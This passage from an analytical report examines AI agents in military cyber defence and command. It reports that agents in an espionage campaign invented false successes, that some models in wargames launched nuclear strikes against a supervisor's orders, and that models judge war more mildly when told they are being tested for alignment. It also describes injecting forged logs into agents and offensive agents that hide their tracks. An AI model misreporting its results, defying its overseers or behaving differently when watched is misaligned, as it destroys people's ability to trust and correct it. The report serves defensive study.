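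The agents often overstated their findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Attackers have kept using agents since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop (2026), these operations included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and the report found that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. A headquarters should therefore expect capable attacks from more groups.

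The 2025 campaign is an imperfect guide to wartime. Anthropic could watch the spies and ban their accounts because they used its service. A state at war could run a model on its own servers, where no supplier could monitor it. The spies also had many targets to choose from. If each of 30 independent targets had a 10% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one success would be 96%. An enemy that needs to get into one particular headquarters can't switch to an easier target, although it can keep trying.

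### Finding and repairing flaws

The defender starts with some advantages. It may have the source code, it can test the whole system, and it can repair a flaw before anyone else knows of it. DARPA's two-year AI Cyber Challenge was an attempt to automate this work. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), competitors' systems had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. A system earned points for a discovery only if it supplied an input that triggered the flaw. A headquarters could adopt the same rule to avoid wasting time when its agents report flaws that do not exist.

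Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old program with the new one. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents both versions in compiled form, without source code or a description of the flaw. The best agent identified the flaw in 88% of tasks and exploited it in 20%. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, but a state that runs its own model could do that too.

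Suppose the invented planning cell's suppliers release ten security fixes a month, and the cell installs each one a month after its release. If the enemy's agents have an independent 20% chance of exploiting each flaw before the cell fixes it, they have an 89% chance of exploiting at least one of the ten. The cell needs time to test the fixes, but it should shorten that time as the enemy's agents improve.

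Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and repair on the same machines. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes. Each team ran two Claude Sonnet 4 agents, one to defend its own computer and one to attack its opponent's. The table gives the results for the 46 teams.

| Result | Share of teams |
|---|---|
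| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 15.2% |
| Attacker got into the opponent's computer | 28.3% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers only by the first measure. By these percentages, 25 teams patched something, but 14 of them failed to keep their services fully running. For a headquarters, a repair that stops the map from loading may be nearly as bad as an intrusion.

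The comparison is rough, because the defenders had full administrative access while the attackers had only a network address, and patching one flaw does not close every way in. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested. Still, the experiment measures defense, which tests of attack alone leave out.

A later study, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), compared attack and repair in five software environments and found that which side had the advantage depended on the system and the type of flaw. It also warns that a repair can stop the original attack and still fail against the next one. The invented cell's staff should therefore have agents attack each repaired program again before they install it.

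The defender will probably have the advantage if it searches its own code for flaws before the attacker does and installs fixes within days. The attacker benefits if the headquarters depends on old, unmaintained components, or if updates must wait for permission to run, which Courtney reported takes three to six months.

### Intrusion and response inside a network

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a defender must secure every route because an attacker needs only one unguarded route. The attacker also chooses when to attack, and could pick the night before an offensive, when the staff are busiest.

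Once inside, however, an intruder usually needs several more steps to reach anything valuable, and each step could reveal the intrusion. If an intrusion takes five steps and the defender has an independent 30% chance of noticing each one, the intruder completes all five unnoticed only about 17% of the time. Fast agents weaken the defender's advantage because they may finish before anyone acts on the first warning.

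In September 2025 the Virginia National Guard and local utilities ran an exercise in which an AI attacker faced human defenders. The organisers left the attacker's network traffic unencrypted so the defenders could see what it was doing. Andre Slonopas, a member of the Guard, told Defense News that the human team was "absolutely defeated" because people could not match the AI's speed.

This is one participant's account, and it gives no times, team sizes or number of systems lost. Readers cannot tell from it whether a skilled human attacker would also have won. Slonopas used the result to argue for cheaper defensive AI, which the defenders in this exercise did not have.

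Experiments with agents on both sides are more encouraging. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attacking agents succeeded 41 to 100% of the time on simulated networks when nobody responded to them. A defending agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 contained an attack on a simulated military intelligence network in 48 minutes without losing any of its 15 computers. On a business network, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised computers by 45%.

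A smaller model on local hardware did equally well on the military network, so a headquarters cut off from its supplier might still be able to defend itself well. In the study, every successful move from one computer to another relied on valid credentials, such as passwords. Short-lived permits would make stolen credentials less useful. Monitoring quality mattered most, since an agent can't respond to unrecorded activity.

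*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines agents with ordinary software, because a large network produces records faster than a language model can read them. Fixed rules respond immediately to known attacks, and agents examine the cases that need more context. On two test networks, the system defended successfully against attacks based on real techniques, including simultaneous attacks by several attackers. The researchers warn that letting language models take unrestricted actions could itself disrupt operations.

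### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that monitoring software records a million events a day, such as logins and opened files, on the invented cell's wider network, and that 100 of them are hostile. The software detects 90% of hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so it raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the software classifies about 99% of events correctly.

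Now suppose the software responds to every alarm by disconnecting a computer for ten minutes. If the alarms are spread through the day and across different computers, about 69 harmless computers are offline at any moment, or 14% of the computers in a headquarters that has 500. If one of them is the server that checks permissions, the tasking agent cannot send any orders.

An enemy who triggers false alarms deliberately could cause such outages without breaking into any of the computers.

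Better detection or a second check can greatly reduce the problem. The table compares several ways of monitoring the same million events.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector with a 1% false-alarm rate | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One detector with a 0.01% false-alarm rate | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two independent detectors at 1%, which must agree | 81 | 100 | 45% |
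| Decoy files that 30% of hostile events and 0.001% of harmless events touch | 30 | 10 | 75% |

The two detectors may make the same mistakes, so real results would probably be worse than those in the third row. Decoys miss most hostile events, but an intruder who takes ten steps, each with an independent 30% chance of touching a decoy, has a 97% chance of touching at least one.

Whether to disconnect a computer also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If only 90 of 10,089 alarms are real, disconnecting is worthwhile only when an intrusion left alone would do at least 111 times as much harm as a needless outage. If two independent detectors must both raise an alarm, the intrusion would need to do only about 1.2 times as much harm. An intruder who reads a few stored menus would hardly do 111 times the harm of an outage, but one who controls the tasking agent might.

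### Task Force Lexington and Project Griffin

The US Army is building agents to defend its networks. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with about ten people. By August, 17 groups were using agents to scan the military network daily, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*. By October, the task force had designed a full Cyber Protection Team of agents, a unit normally staffed by people who search for intruders and secure networks.

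US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) starts each AI agent with a narrow role and little freedom. The agents first practise in an isolated environment, and people check and retrain them before giving them more to do (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none had strayed yet. A board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Eubank also said that an agent did in two days what took a support officer six months, but he did not compare their accuracy.

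The Army's Project Griffin would let agents act against intruders. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* describes software that isolates computers or blocks traffic once suspicious activity reaches a set threshold. The first two companies, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, share a $2.6 million pilot, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

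DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* reports that the Army asked for a kill switch that stops pending higher-level actions within seconds and an undo function that reverses commands the agents have already triggered. Both should limit the damage from mistakes. Administrators must also be able to adjust how confident the software has to be before it takes each kind of action.

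The thresholds are probably the most important of these. In the invented example, a false alarm comes every nine seconds, so nobody could review each one. An officer could stop the outages with the kill switch, but that would also stop the response to the real attacks. The undo function could reconnect a computer, but an urgent order sent during the outage would still be late.

Published figures are not enough to judge how well Griffin would work. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that the Army's existing monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detected 87% of malicious activity as a prototype, and The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that it now detects roughly 90%. Neither report gives a false-alarm rate. The Army is still deciding which actions agents may take, and MeriTalk (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that a person remains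 involved in all the agents' work.

That could change in a war. In April 2026, the Army and executives from 14 technology companies discussed a fictional Pacific conflict in which AI attacks came faster than people could respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested afterwards that the Army might accept more risk from autonomous agents in wartime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The half-day discussion assumed the attackers' speed without testing it. War also makes outages more harmful, since commanders need their networks most when attacks are most frequent, so being at war is not enough reason to lower every threshold.

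The defending agents also need protection. They can disconnect computers and install patches across the network, so an enemy who hijacked one would gain those powers. According to DefenseScoop, an Army official said at a conference that vulnerable agents could leave the service more exposed. Because an agent could be hijacked, the kill switch should run outside the agents' control and require a trusted person's authority.

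### Deceiving the attacker's agents

Attacking agents have to read files, web pages and logs that the defender controls, so the defender can plant false evidence in them, much as an enemy might plant it for a planning cell. The Army plans to do this in another part of the programme that includes Griffin. Pugh said that decoys would draw attackers away from the most valuable systems and make them use up their tokens, for which model suppliers usually charge.

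*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 11 web-hacking puzzles, then added traps such as fake solutions and links to decoy pages. Without traps, the agents solved 41% of the puzzles. When they succeeded despite the traps, they typically needed 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. Some models followed decoys or submitted false answers, while others were largely unaffected.

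The extra tokens would hardly matter to a state. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million, 2,000 tokens cost two cents. The extra turns help the defender more, because each is another chance to notice the intruder. If that chance is 1% per turn, 20 more turns add about an 18% chance of detection. An attacker may also waste an important opportunity on the wrong computer.

These traps were fixed in advance, and the agents were not warned to expect deception. A warned agent might do better, while a defender who adjusted the traps during an attack might fool more agents. The agents in the 2025 espionage campaign reported false successes even without deliberate traps, so human operators may already distrust their agents' reports. Plausible fake passwords and plans would give operators more to check.

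Intruders can use the same method against the defender. Golinelli and colleagues give the example of a forged log entry showing that someone has already fixed a problem, which could lead a security agent to stop investigating. Defending agents should therefore check such claims against records that an intruder can't alter. The staff also need a private list of their decoys so that their own planner never treats a fake supply depot as real.

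### When both sides use the same models

Opposing forces may run models from the same company, or even the same model. The Chinese group in the 2025 campaign used Claude while American command software was also using it for language features. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes an effort to run models from OpenAI, Google and others on the most secret US networks. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said the command's systems should be able to run even an open Chinese model if operators wanted one.

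Hostile text that works on one copy of a model will often work on another, although different instructions and permissions can change the result. Each side can therefore look for attacks on the other by testing its own agents. Weaknesses may also spread when one company privately copies another's model. Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of trying to replicate Claude's capabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). If a company trains a model on Claude's answers, that model could pick up some of Claude's errors.

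A shared flaw also creates an awkward choice for whoever finds it first. Suppose American analysts discover text that hijacks a widely used model. They could report it to the supplier, who might repair the model for both sides. Or they could keep it secret to use against enemy agents, while their own agents remain vulnerable. A private filter might protect their own agents, but only against versions of the attack it recognises.

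Using the same model as the enemy can also help the defender. Suppose the enemy's agents would eventually find 100 flaws in the invented cell's software. If the defender searches first with the same model and finds 80 of them, 20 remain for the enemy. A very different model might find only 50 of them, leaving 50. These numbers are also invented, but the example shows a reason for the defender to search with every model the enemy is likely to have. Using Chinese models this way would require a waiver under the US law described earlier.

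Variety is more useful for monitoring. If the invented cell's fusion agent and its monitoring agent use the same model, one hostile text might deceive both. The monitoring agent should use a different model, and ordinary software should enforce its most important limits.

### Attacking the other side's decision systems

American plans also include offensive agents. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents outlining an Army Cyber Command project called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through an adversary's computer systems by themselves and "neutralize" targets. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the agents would copy themselves to other computers, send few messages home and delete themselves afterwards. Nobody outside the project knows whether a working tool exists.

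According to a project page, the agents "must operate with minimal human oversight". Novotny of Cyber Command had earlier ruled out fully autonomous use in comments to Axios. The two statements may be compatible if a person approves the mission and the agents then work alone. But stealth makes the agents harder to control, because an agent that rarely communicates can't easily receive an order to stop. Experts warned Biddle that such agents might pass through civilian networks on their way to a target.

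A headquarters facing similar enemy agents would need to watch for unusual activity on its own network, including between computers that normally trust each other, because it could not rely on spotting the agents' messages to the outside. The agents' silence would also put the enemy at a disadvantage, because its operators could not easily warn the agents that they had found a decoy.

Chinese doctrine gives decision systems a high priority as targets. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), describes a doctrine of weakening an opponent's decision-making before a conflict begins. It cites Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 RAND study of what Chinese military writers call system destruction warfare. This kind of warfare aims to paralyse an opponent by breaking the connections between its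 sensors, commanders and weapons, so that its forces cannot fight together.

The doctrine as RAND described it predates today's agents, and the connection to them is FDD's own. FDD sees the doctrine as consistent with Chinese intrusions such as BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that stayed hidden for a long time in widely used business systems. These intrusions are equally consistent with ordinary spying, and the next section covers what happens when a government can't tell which it is facing. The Chinese procurement requests CSET studied are better evidence that China wants its own decision software, which would give its opponents similar targets.

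### Whether faster decisions win

Faster planning gives the biggest advantage to the side that gets it first. Suppose agents cut the invented cell's planning time for a convoy from three hours to three minutes, about the gain reported from the exercise in Morocco. If the convoy then takes six hours to load and drive, the total falls from nine hours to just over six. If the enemy's staff get the same agents, the advantage disappears. Cutting planning further, from three minutes to one, would save less than 1% of the total, so more trucks or a better road would then help more than a faster model.

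Two minutes can still matter a great deal when a missile will arrive in ten. The value of speed therefore depends on how much of the process is spent thinking, and for ground logistics that share may soon be very small. Jensen and Strohmeyer conclude in their study of AI-assisted staffs (reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2025) that "tempo beats mass", but they base this on the language models' scores described earlier, not on a contest between real staffs.

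Deciding quickly can make deception easier. If a patrol needs an hour to check a report but the staff act on it after three minutes, an enemy decoy has to last only three minutes, instead of an hour followed by a close inspection. The enemy's agents could also watch how the headquarters reacts to each false report and use what they learn to improve the next one.

A commander might use some of the time saved in planning to check the evidence. In the convoy example, the hypothetical cell saves three hours, so it could spend one on a patrol and still be almost two hours faster than before. The faster side is likely to gain if its information is reliable and its units can move as soon as they receive orders. The slower side may do better if it can falsify the faster side's reports or break into its software, because the faster side will then send its convoys down the wrong road sooner.

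## How attacks on command software can lead to escalation

Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict, intended or not. A cyber attack that sends one convoy down the wrong road will rarely cause it. Escalation is more likely when an attack changes what a government believes about its enemy's plans or its own ability to keep fighting, because either belief can be a reason to strike first.

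Most research on the subject concerns nuclear war, where a mistake would do the most harm. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) distinguishes deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation and accidents. A state escalates deliberately when it uses nuclear weapons to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. It escalates inadvertently when a conventional operation has nuclear consequences that its planners did not foresee. In an accident, a nuclear weapon is used without anyone deciding to use it, for example because an operator misunderstands an order.

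### Blindness and false warnings

Suppose an enemy jams a headquarters' links and takes down its map during a crisis. The staff can no longer see the other side's forces. An attacker would want them blind just before a strike, so the outage looks like a sign that one is coming. They also expect to lose more of their ability to give orders as time passes. Under this pressure, which strategists call "use it or lose it", their government may decide to fire its missiles while the order can still get through.

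In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) cite Stephen Cimbala's worry that a government that discovers a vulnerability in its command system might strike without waiting to find out more. But they think it could also plausibly decide to compromise, because it has learned that it is weaker than it thought.

The pressure depends partly on how the network is built. According to Schneider, a network with a few large hubs and few routes between them can collapse after one successful attack, while a network of many small nodes with several routes between them keeps working. Modern warning networks have many sensors but send their data to a few processing centres. The invented planning cell is built the same way, with everything its sensors detect going through one fusion agent.

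An attacker can also leave the system running and change the data in it. Schneider considers this the most dangerous kind of cyber attack for escalation. For example, a false report of an attack could enter a processing centre, and the software could turn it into a convincing picture of an attack that leaders have minutes to respond to. If the staff discover the manipulation, they may stop trusting anything the system shows, including true reports that no attack is under way.

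A declassified history cited by Gartzke and Lindsay records accidental false warnings of missile launches at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. Faulty computer parts, loose circuits and a training tape loaded into the live system caused these warnings, and NORAD recognised the errors in time. An attacker might cause similar warnings on purpose, but would have to do so without anyone noticing.

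A state that causes a false warning of its own nuclear attack will probably do so by accident, through a smaller deception that goes wrong, such as phantom aircraft meant only to draw off some fighters. It has little reason to forge such a warning deliberately. A third country might forge one to make two others fight.

### Spying that looks like preparation

Breaking into a command network to read its files requires much the same access as breaking in to disable it. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls the resulting problem the cybersecurity dilemma. One state enters a rival's network to learn whether the rival plans to attack. The rival finds the intruder, cannot tell whether it came to spy or to disable the network, and prepares for the worst by raising its alert level and breaking into the first state's network. The first state then finds that intrusion and takes it as proof of its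 suspicions.

A defender who finds an intrusion can reasonably interpret it as either espionage or part of an attack. Lindsay (2019) writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that states have incentives to penetrate nuclear command systems for intelligence in peacetime and to attack nuclear forces in wartime. The BRICKSTORM intrusions described earlier are ambiguous in the same way. Agents could make the purpose harder to judge, because the same agent can copy or delete files depending on its instructions, which the defender may never see.

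This path to escalation requires an attacker to first gain access to the command software. The Munk School's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War* reproduces a passage in which Lindsay says that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to attack nuclear command systems, but that gaining remote access and covert control is extremely difficult. A regional planning cell that reads public web pages is probably an easier target than a nuclear command post.

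### Conventional attacks that reach nuclear command

Entanglement is the use of the same systems for conventional and nuclear missions, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues that this could turn a conventional war nuclear without either side intending it. An example he gives in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* can be extended by one step:

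1. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attacks on the United States, but they also detect conventional missiles aimed at targets in Europe.
2. During a conventional war, Russia attacks the satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past European defences.
3. Washington loses part of its ability to see a nuclear attack coming, and concludes that Russia is preparing one.
4. Washington puts its nuclear forces on higher alert, which Moscow may take for preparation in turn.

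Acton calls the mistake in the third step a misinterpreted warning. Escalation can also occur through a damage-limitation window, in which a state fears that it will soon lose the ability to destroy or intercept enemy missiles and acts while it still can. This mechanism does not require a mistake about intentions.

In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton gives four reasons why the risk of escalation is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons have become better at reaching command systems, more of those systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions, the United States has cut back on spares to save money, and American, Russian and Chinese doctrines all provide for attacking such systems in a conventional war. China also appeared to be considering a policy of launching its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. Under such a policy, a conventional American strike on Chinese warning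 radars could make Beijing fear that it must use its missiles or lose them. The United States warned in 2018 that it might respond to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command systems with nuclear weapons, a threat that Acton considers disproportionate and easy to dismiss as bluster.

Data fusion can increase entanglement. Schneider points out that processing centres handle conventional and nuclear warning data in the same way, which improves warning but also makes the centres more tempting targets. A common network of agents like the one the Pentagon wants would become another shared target if it also drew on early-warning data.

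### Access that nobody can reveal

A country can deter an enemy by showing off its missiles, because the enemy can do little about them. But if the country reveals that it has secret access to the enemy's command system, the enemy fixes the vulnerability that allowed it. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that such access can help a country win a war but does almost nothing to prevent one.

In a simple example, two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. At first both believe that state A has a 40% chance of winning all of it. A therefore expects 30 from a war (40 minus 10) and B expects 50 (60 minus 10), so any division that gives A between 30 and 50 is better for both than fighting.

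If A secretly gains access to B's command system and believes its chance of winning has risen to 80%, it will no longer accept less than 70 of the 100 at stake. B, unaware of this, still insists on at least 50, so no peaceful division satisfies both. If A could prove its advantage without losing it, B would settle for 10 and a deal would be possible again. But proof would destroy the advantage, so A has a reason to attack before B happens to install an update that removes its access.

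Gartzke and Lindsay describe an alleged American Cold War programme, CANOPY WING, whose documents reached East German intelligence. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications immediately before an attack and to imitate commanders with computer-simulated voices. Such a plan works only once, since the enemy will eventually recover and rebuild its systems. Lindsay notes in *Digital Strangelove* that strict classification also makes it harder for officials on the side planning an attack to coordinate, so their diplomats could be negotiating without knowing what their own commanders plan to use.

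### Automated reactions and misread faults

Automated systems on opposing sides could escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to a flash crash, in which trading programs trigger one another and prices collapse before people can intervene. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders program fixed "red lines" into their drones to look tough. One violation triggers a response that crosses the other side's red line, which triggers another response.

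Whether such a loop grows depends on the size of each response. Suppose one side readies ten aircraft, and software on both sides always readies 20% more than it detects on the other side. After ten responses, the number is about 62. If the software readied 10% fewer than it detected, the number would fall to between three and four. Leaders would have ten hours to notice the growth at one response an hour, but only ten minutes at one a minute. These rules are invented, and both works describe possible futures, not actual events. Requiring a person's approval would slow the loop only if that person stopped to ask why the numbers kept rising.

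Faults can also look like attacks. If a command system fails during a crisis, staff who are expecting sabotage may retaliate against an enemy who did nothing. They could make this mistake with a failure like the Starlink outage in Ukraine described earlier, which an executive blamed on the company's own software. Agents are likely to cause more failures that are hard to explain. If the invented cell's reader agent tries to use a tool outside its role, the cause may be a hijacking, a bad update or an ordinary error, and staff may need hours with the logs to find out which.

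### A threshold for striking first

A simple model covers several of these paths. Let p be the probability leaders assign to an imminent enemy attack. If they strike when no attack was coming, they suffer a loss of C. If they wait and the attack comes, they lose L more than if they had struck first.

The expected harm from a mistaken strike is (1 − p)C, and the expected extra harm from waiting is pL. Striking looks better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + L).

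| Situation | C | L | Strike looks better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command would survive an attack fairly well | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Command would suffer badly | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Command would suffer badly, but leaders think they can switch off the enemy's retaliation | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| A mistaken strike would start a nuclear war | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

Hardening a command system reduces L. If backup servers and a second command post lower L from 100 to 25, the threshold rises from 50% to 80%, so leaders can wait even when the news is much more alarming.

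Deception changes p instead. In the earlier example of warnings about the convoy's road, three copies of one report justified a belief of 32%, but staff who mistook them for independent reports would reach 97%. Whether the command system is sturdy or fragile, 32% is below its threshold and 97% is above it.

An attack on command software can raise both p and L at once. Suppose leaders with a sturdy system put the chance of attack, p, at 30%, well below their 80% threshold for striking. The enemy then knocks out part of the system. Leaders raise p to 60% because this looks like the start of a larger attack. They also fear losing the rest of the system, so L rises from 25 to 100 and the threshold falls to 50%. Striking now looks better because p exceeds the threshold, although neither change alone would have been enough.

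The model leaves out a great deal. It allows a government only to strike or wait, but real governments can also disperse their forces, check with another sensor or telephone the enemy. Nobody knows C or L in advance, and many leaders would refuse to start a nuclear war even if the calculation favoured it. Most importantly, the enemy in the model does not react. A real enemy has its own threshold, and its p rises if it thinks the other side is close to striking. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, takes a step towards including this reaction. It starts from the game of chicken, in which each player hopes the other will swerve, and adds uncertainty about a cyber capability for preventing a launch, which one or both players may have.

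### How people behaved in wargames

The best evidence from human players comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which reports a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces.

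The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber exploit that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time. They told some teams that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The other details stayed the same.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
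| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. Fear of being cut off did not lead to the early strikes that many theorists had predicted. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

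The threshold model can account for this. If half of all attempted strikes would fail but still provoke a war, striking first gains only half as much, so L falls from 100 to 50 and the threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

Exploits had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that also had a vulnerability. Over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included such an attack in their plans. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for that scenario described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on a cyber attack, and 19 of those combined it with other military action. The handouts used nearly the same wording about uncertainty for the exploit and the vulnerability, but players were more confident in their own attack than afraid of the enemy's.

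Vulnerability did create a different danger, because some teams handed launch authority to lower commanders or planned to automate it to make sure they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system alone. Under that order, a fault mistaken for sabotage could start a nuclear war. An ordinary headquarters might also be tempted to delegate authority, though with lower stakes. For example, the invented cell's commander, worried about jamming, might give the forward post's tasking agent wider powers, making an unintended clash more likely.

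These results should be treated with caution. The difference between 21% and 11% could easily be chance, because only about 9% of teams, ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario. The teams had no live opponent, and they read about their vulnerability in a calm briefing instead of watching their screens fail. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit much stronger than a real one would probably be. The game shows how people react when their command system is threatened, but it involved no AI advisers, so it doesn't show how people would react to advice from a threatened system.

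### How language models behave in simulated crises

Research on models began with a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which language models ran eight invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. The same paper describes a 2025 test of 12 later models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

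How far a model escalates also depends on how its user sets it up. In a reply to Rivera and colleagues, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) took a model that was likely to escalate and changed its prompt and its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. These two changes gave the researchers substantial control over how far the model escalated. A headquarters that controls its own prompts could use them to limit escalation, but an intruder who could rewrite those prompts might increase it.

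Drinkall adapted the 2024 design to study targeting. In each of 90 simulations, one model ran six countries for 14 turns and chose from 30 actions. All three models struck civilian targets, but Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average estimated deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The death estimates come from a few historical cases per target type, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting casualties.

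In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced what it intended to do but was free to act differently. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

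Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a time limit. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing, to 900, where 450 marks tactical nuclear use. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios themselves. Still, a headquarters that tests its AI planner only on problems without deadlines could miss how it behaves when time is short.

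These rates are not comparable to the 9% of human teams that used nuclear weapons, because the models played long games that one side had to win, while the people wrote a single plan for each scenario.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time but threatened it in 8 to 22% of answers, depending on the model. These rates are much lower than Payne's, perhaps because each question was separate and no opponent responded to the models' choices.

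The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked such a model only once could not tell that asking again might produce very different advice. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have been more consistent. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, a military supplier.

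Small changes in wording can also change the models' answers. In the same study, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4 to 8 percentage points more often when the text said that the state's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

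Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found a larger effect. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 situations. Adding a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. It also reduced the number of models influenced most by the chance of victory from 17 to eight. Civilian deaths had the most influence on the other 12. A model that seems peaceful in an obvious safety test may therefore give quite different advice in a military headquarters.

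### What these simulations did not test

None of these experiments appears to have tested the same model in the same crisis with and without manipulated information. None placed a model in a command system that an enemy had partly taken over, or told a model that its sensors might be compromised.

Payne's simulation came closest to testing such an attack. With a small probability, it replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the move was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war, an accident had pushed it there from an already extreme choice. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. However, the opponent always received a true report of a real move and had to guess only the intention behind it, so the simulation did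 not test how models respond to a forged report of a move that never happened.

In *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark based on a strategy game, 46 matches ended with a nuclear launch, and the loser had no warning in any of them. The game includes an early-warning signal, but it never went off, so the effect of even a true warning is still unknown.

The published rates therefore cannot show whether a deceived or hijacked planner would recommend escalation more often, whether a model would notice the deception, or whether a commander would follow its advice. The experiments with added sentences suggest that text can shift a model's advice, but the researchers put those sentences in the question, while an enemy would first have to get them past the reader agent. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more wargames on how AI affects people's decisions in a crisis. Those wargames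 would be even more useful if some of the AI's advice were false without the players knowing.

### The evidence for restraint

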